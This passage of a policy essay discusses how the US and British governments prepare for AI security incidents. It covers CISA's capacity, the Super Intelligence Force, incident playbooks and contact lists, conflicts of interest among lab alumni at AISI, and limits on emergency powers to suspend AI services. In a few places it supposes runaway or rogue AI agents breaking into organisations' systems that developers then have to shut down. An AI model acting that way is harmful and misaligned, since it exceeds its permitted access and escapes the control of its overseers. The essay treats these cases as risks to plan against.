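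CISA still works on AI. It signed the distillation advisory of September 2026 and one of the encryption statements in December. But writing advice takes far fewer people than visiting a hundred hospitals to help staff follow it, and the small operators left out of the first access to Mythos need visits most. The best test of the administration's case would be to compare how long victims wait for help now with how long they waited in 2024.

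### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Clayton is a lawyer who used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in AI research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

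The Super Intelligence Force has to recommend what the federal government should do about AI by 1 February 2027. It will also review how companies and agencies report AI break-ins, and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has (STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). Looking at existing powers could be useful because Congress can take years to grant new ones.

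By early December the Force was not known to have published any findings, but other departments had begun to reorganise in response to it. In a memorandum of 13 October, the Justice Department set up its own task force, partly to deal with Clayton's group. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors may have to tell this task force before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. That could prevent two offices from pursuing the same company separately. It would also give political appointees an early chance to discourage a case.

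Andrew Ferguson's membership of the Force creates a similar difficulty. The Force's first stated aim is to keep America ahead in AI, and Ferguson chairs the FTC, which investigates the companies expected to do that. The Force could reduce the conflict by leaving him out of its discussions of individual companies.

### Preparing for an AI emergency

In late November an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, forced services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, though investigators had not finished. He ordered an investigation, a review of the lessons and a check of every department's defences. A government can do a good deal of this work before an attack:

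- It names one person who is in charge, and a deputy, with authority to take a public website offline at night.
- It agrees on triggers, such as one developer's agents entering three organisations' systems within a day, so that nobody spends the first hours debating whether the event is serious.
- It keeps a list of telephone numbers for developers, cloud companies, hospitals and foreign agencies, and rings them regularly to check that someone answers.
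- Its lawyers work out in advance which powers apply to which event.
- It practises, with the people who would really have to decide.

The contact list takes little effort and makes a large difference. If each person on it independently has a 70% chance of answering on a Saturday night, the chance that nobody answers is 30% with one name on the list and about 3% with three. OpenAI's message about Medicare sat unread for 36 hours because it went to a public inbox.

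Checking which legal powers the government has takes longer. If government lawyers had studied the problem before the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models, they might have found an order that stopped the dangerous uses without cutting off defenders. They might also have found that no such power existed, which is better to learn before the power is needed.

A 2016 US presidential directive names the agencies in charge of responding to a major cyberattack. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security (which includes CISA) helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. The directive is less suited to a runaway AI agent, because the quickest remedy may be for the developer to shut the agent down, and none of the three has a clear power to order that.

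CISA held the first federal exercise for an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia and worked through a simulated attack on a system that used AI. After a second exercise that September, CISA published a voluntary plan, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, in January 2025. Much of it lists what a company should tell CISA about an incident and whom CISA would then inform, which suggests that the participants had not known this. CISA began to lose staff within weeks, and the council that protected such conversations between agencies and companies closed in March.

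An exercise is also wasted if nobody acts on its findings. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had completed only 8 of the 22 recommendations. Parliament could have noticed the delay earlier if each recommendation had had a named official and a public deadline.

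Britain is spending £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. A bill before Parliament would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government has promised only to review whether its own services should be covered. The benefits department could therefore be attacked again without having to meet the reporting deadline that would apply to a water company.

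### Staff who come from the labs

AISI's chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In Washington, Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Officials with these backgrounds may think well of their old colleagues or hope to return to their former employers.

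Governments can't simply avoid hiring former AI company staff, because few people elsewhere have trained or attacked a large model. AISI has also found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which suggests that its staff don't crudely favour their old employers. A subtler bias could still affect which risks they choose to study. Someone who believes that her old employer's approach basically works may test the company's safeguards thoroughly and never ask whether it should have trained the model.

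Financial interests are easier to deal with. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as if it might soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a $100,000 stake from the start of 2023 would have grown to about $22 million, ignoring dilution by later investors. Requiring everyone to sell would deter some good candidates, but having a tester who could gain or lose millions depending on the result would be worse.

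Two other safeguards are to keep testers from working on their former employer's models for a year or two, and to make them wait before joining a company they have tested. A long unpaid wait would be a lot to ask of an engineer who has already given up most of her salary. A six-month wait on government pay would be fairer and would cost up to £72,500 per person at AISI's top rate.

### Findings that depend on goodwill

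AISI has a reason to avoid criticising companies whose permission it needs, and it also accepts help from companies it tests. OpenAI and Microsoft support its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI behave as intended, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The research may be excellent, but AISI should keep this money away from the teams that judge OpenAI's models.

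Readers can't tell from AISI's published criticisms whether it softens its findings, because any it softened or left out would appear in full only in its private reports. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could compare a sample of the private reports with the public versions. AISI could also publish which models it asked to test, when each company provided them, and which companies refused. The public could then see if a company stopped cooperating after a harsh report.

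A legal right of access, like the one the EU AI Office has, removes more of the pressure, but companies may then provide only what the law requires.

### Emergency powers that stay

Officials who can shut down an AI service in an emergency could also use the power against a company that has annoyed them, or keep it after the danger has passed. The United States has a poor record of ending emergencies. President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it in 2025. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. Members of both parties have proposed that an emergency should end after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue it.

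Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already works much like that. In an emergency, which can include the disruption of electronic communications, ministers may make temporary laws if existing ones are insufficient or too slow. These lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The temporary laws cannot ban strikes or create offences punishable by more than three months in prison. No government used these powers in the Act's first two decades, partly because ministers preferred ordinary laws that limited them less. In the 2020 pandemic they relied on public health law and a new statute, and Parliament often debated their rules only after these had taken effect.

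Limits on emergency powers protect people only if ministers can't do the same things more easily under ordinary law. For AI, a statute could name the only power officials may use to suspend a service, require them to give written reasons within a day, and let the company go to a judge within a week. It should also make the government pay for the resulting losses if the judge finds there was no good reason for the suspension, since officials will shut down businesses too readily if the government never has to pay.
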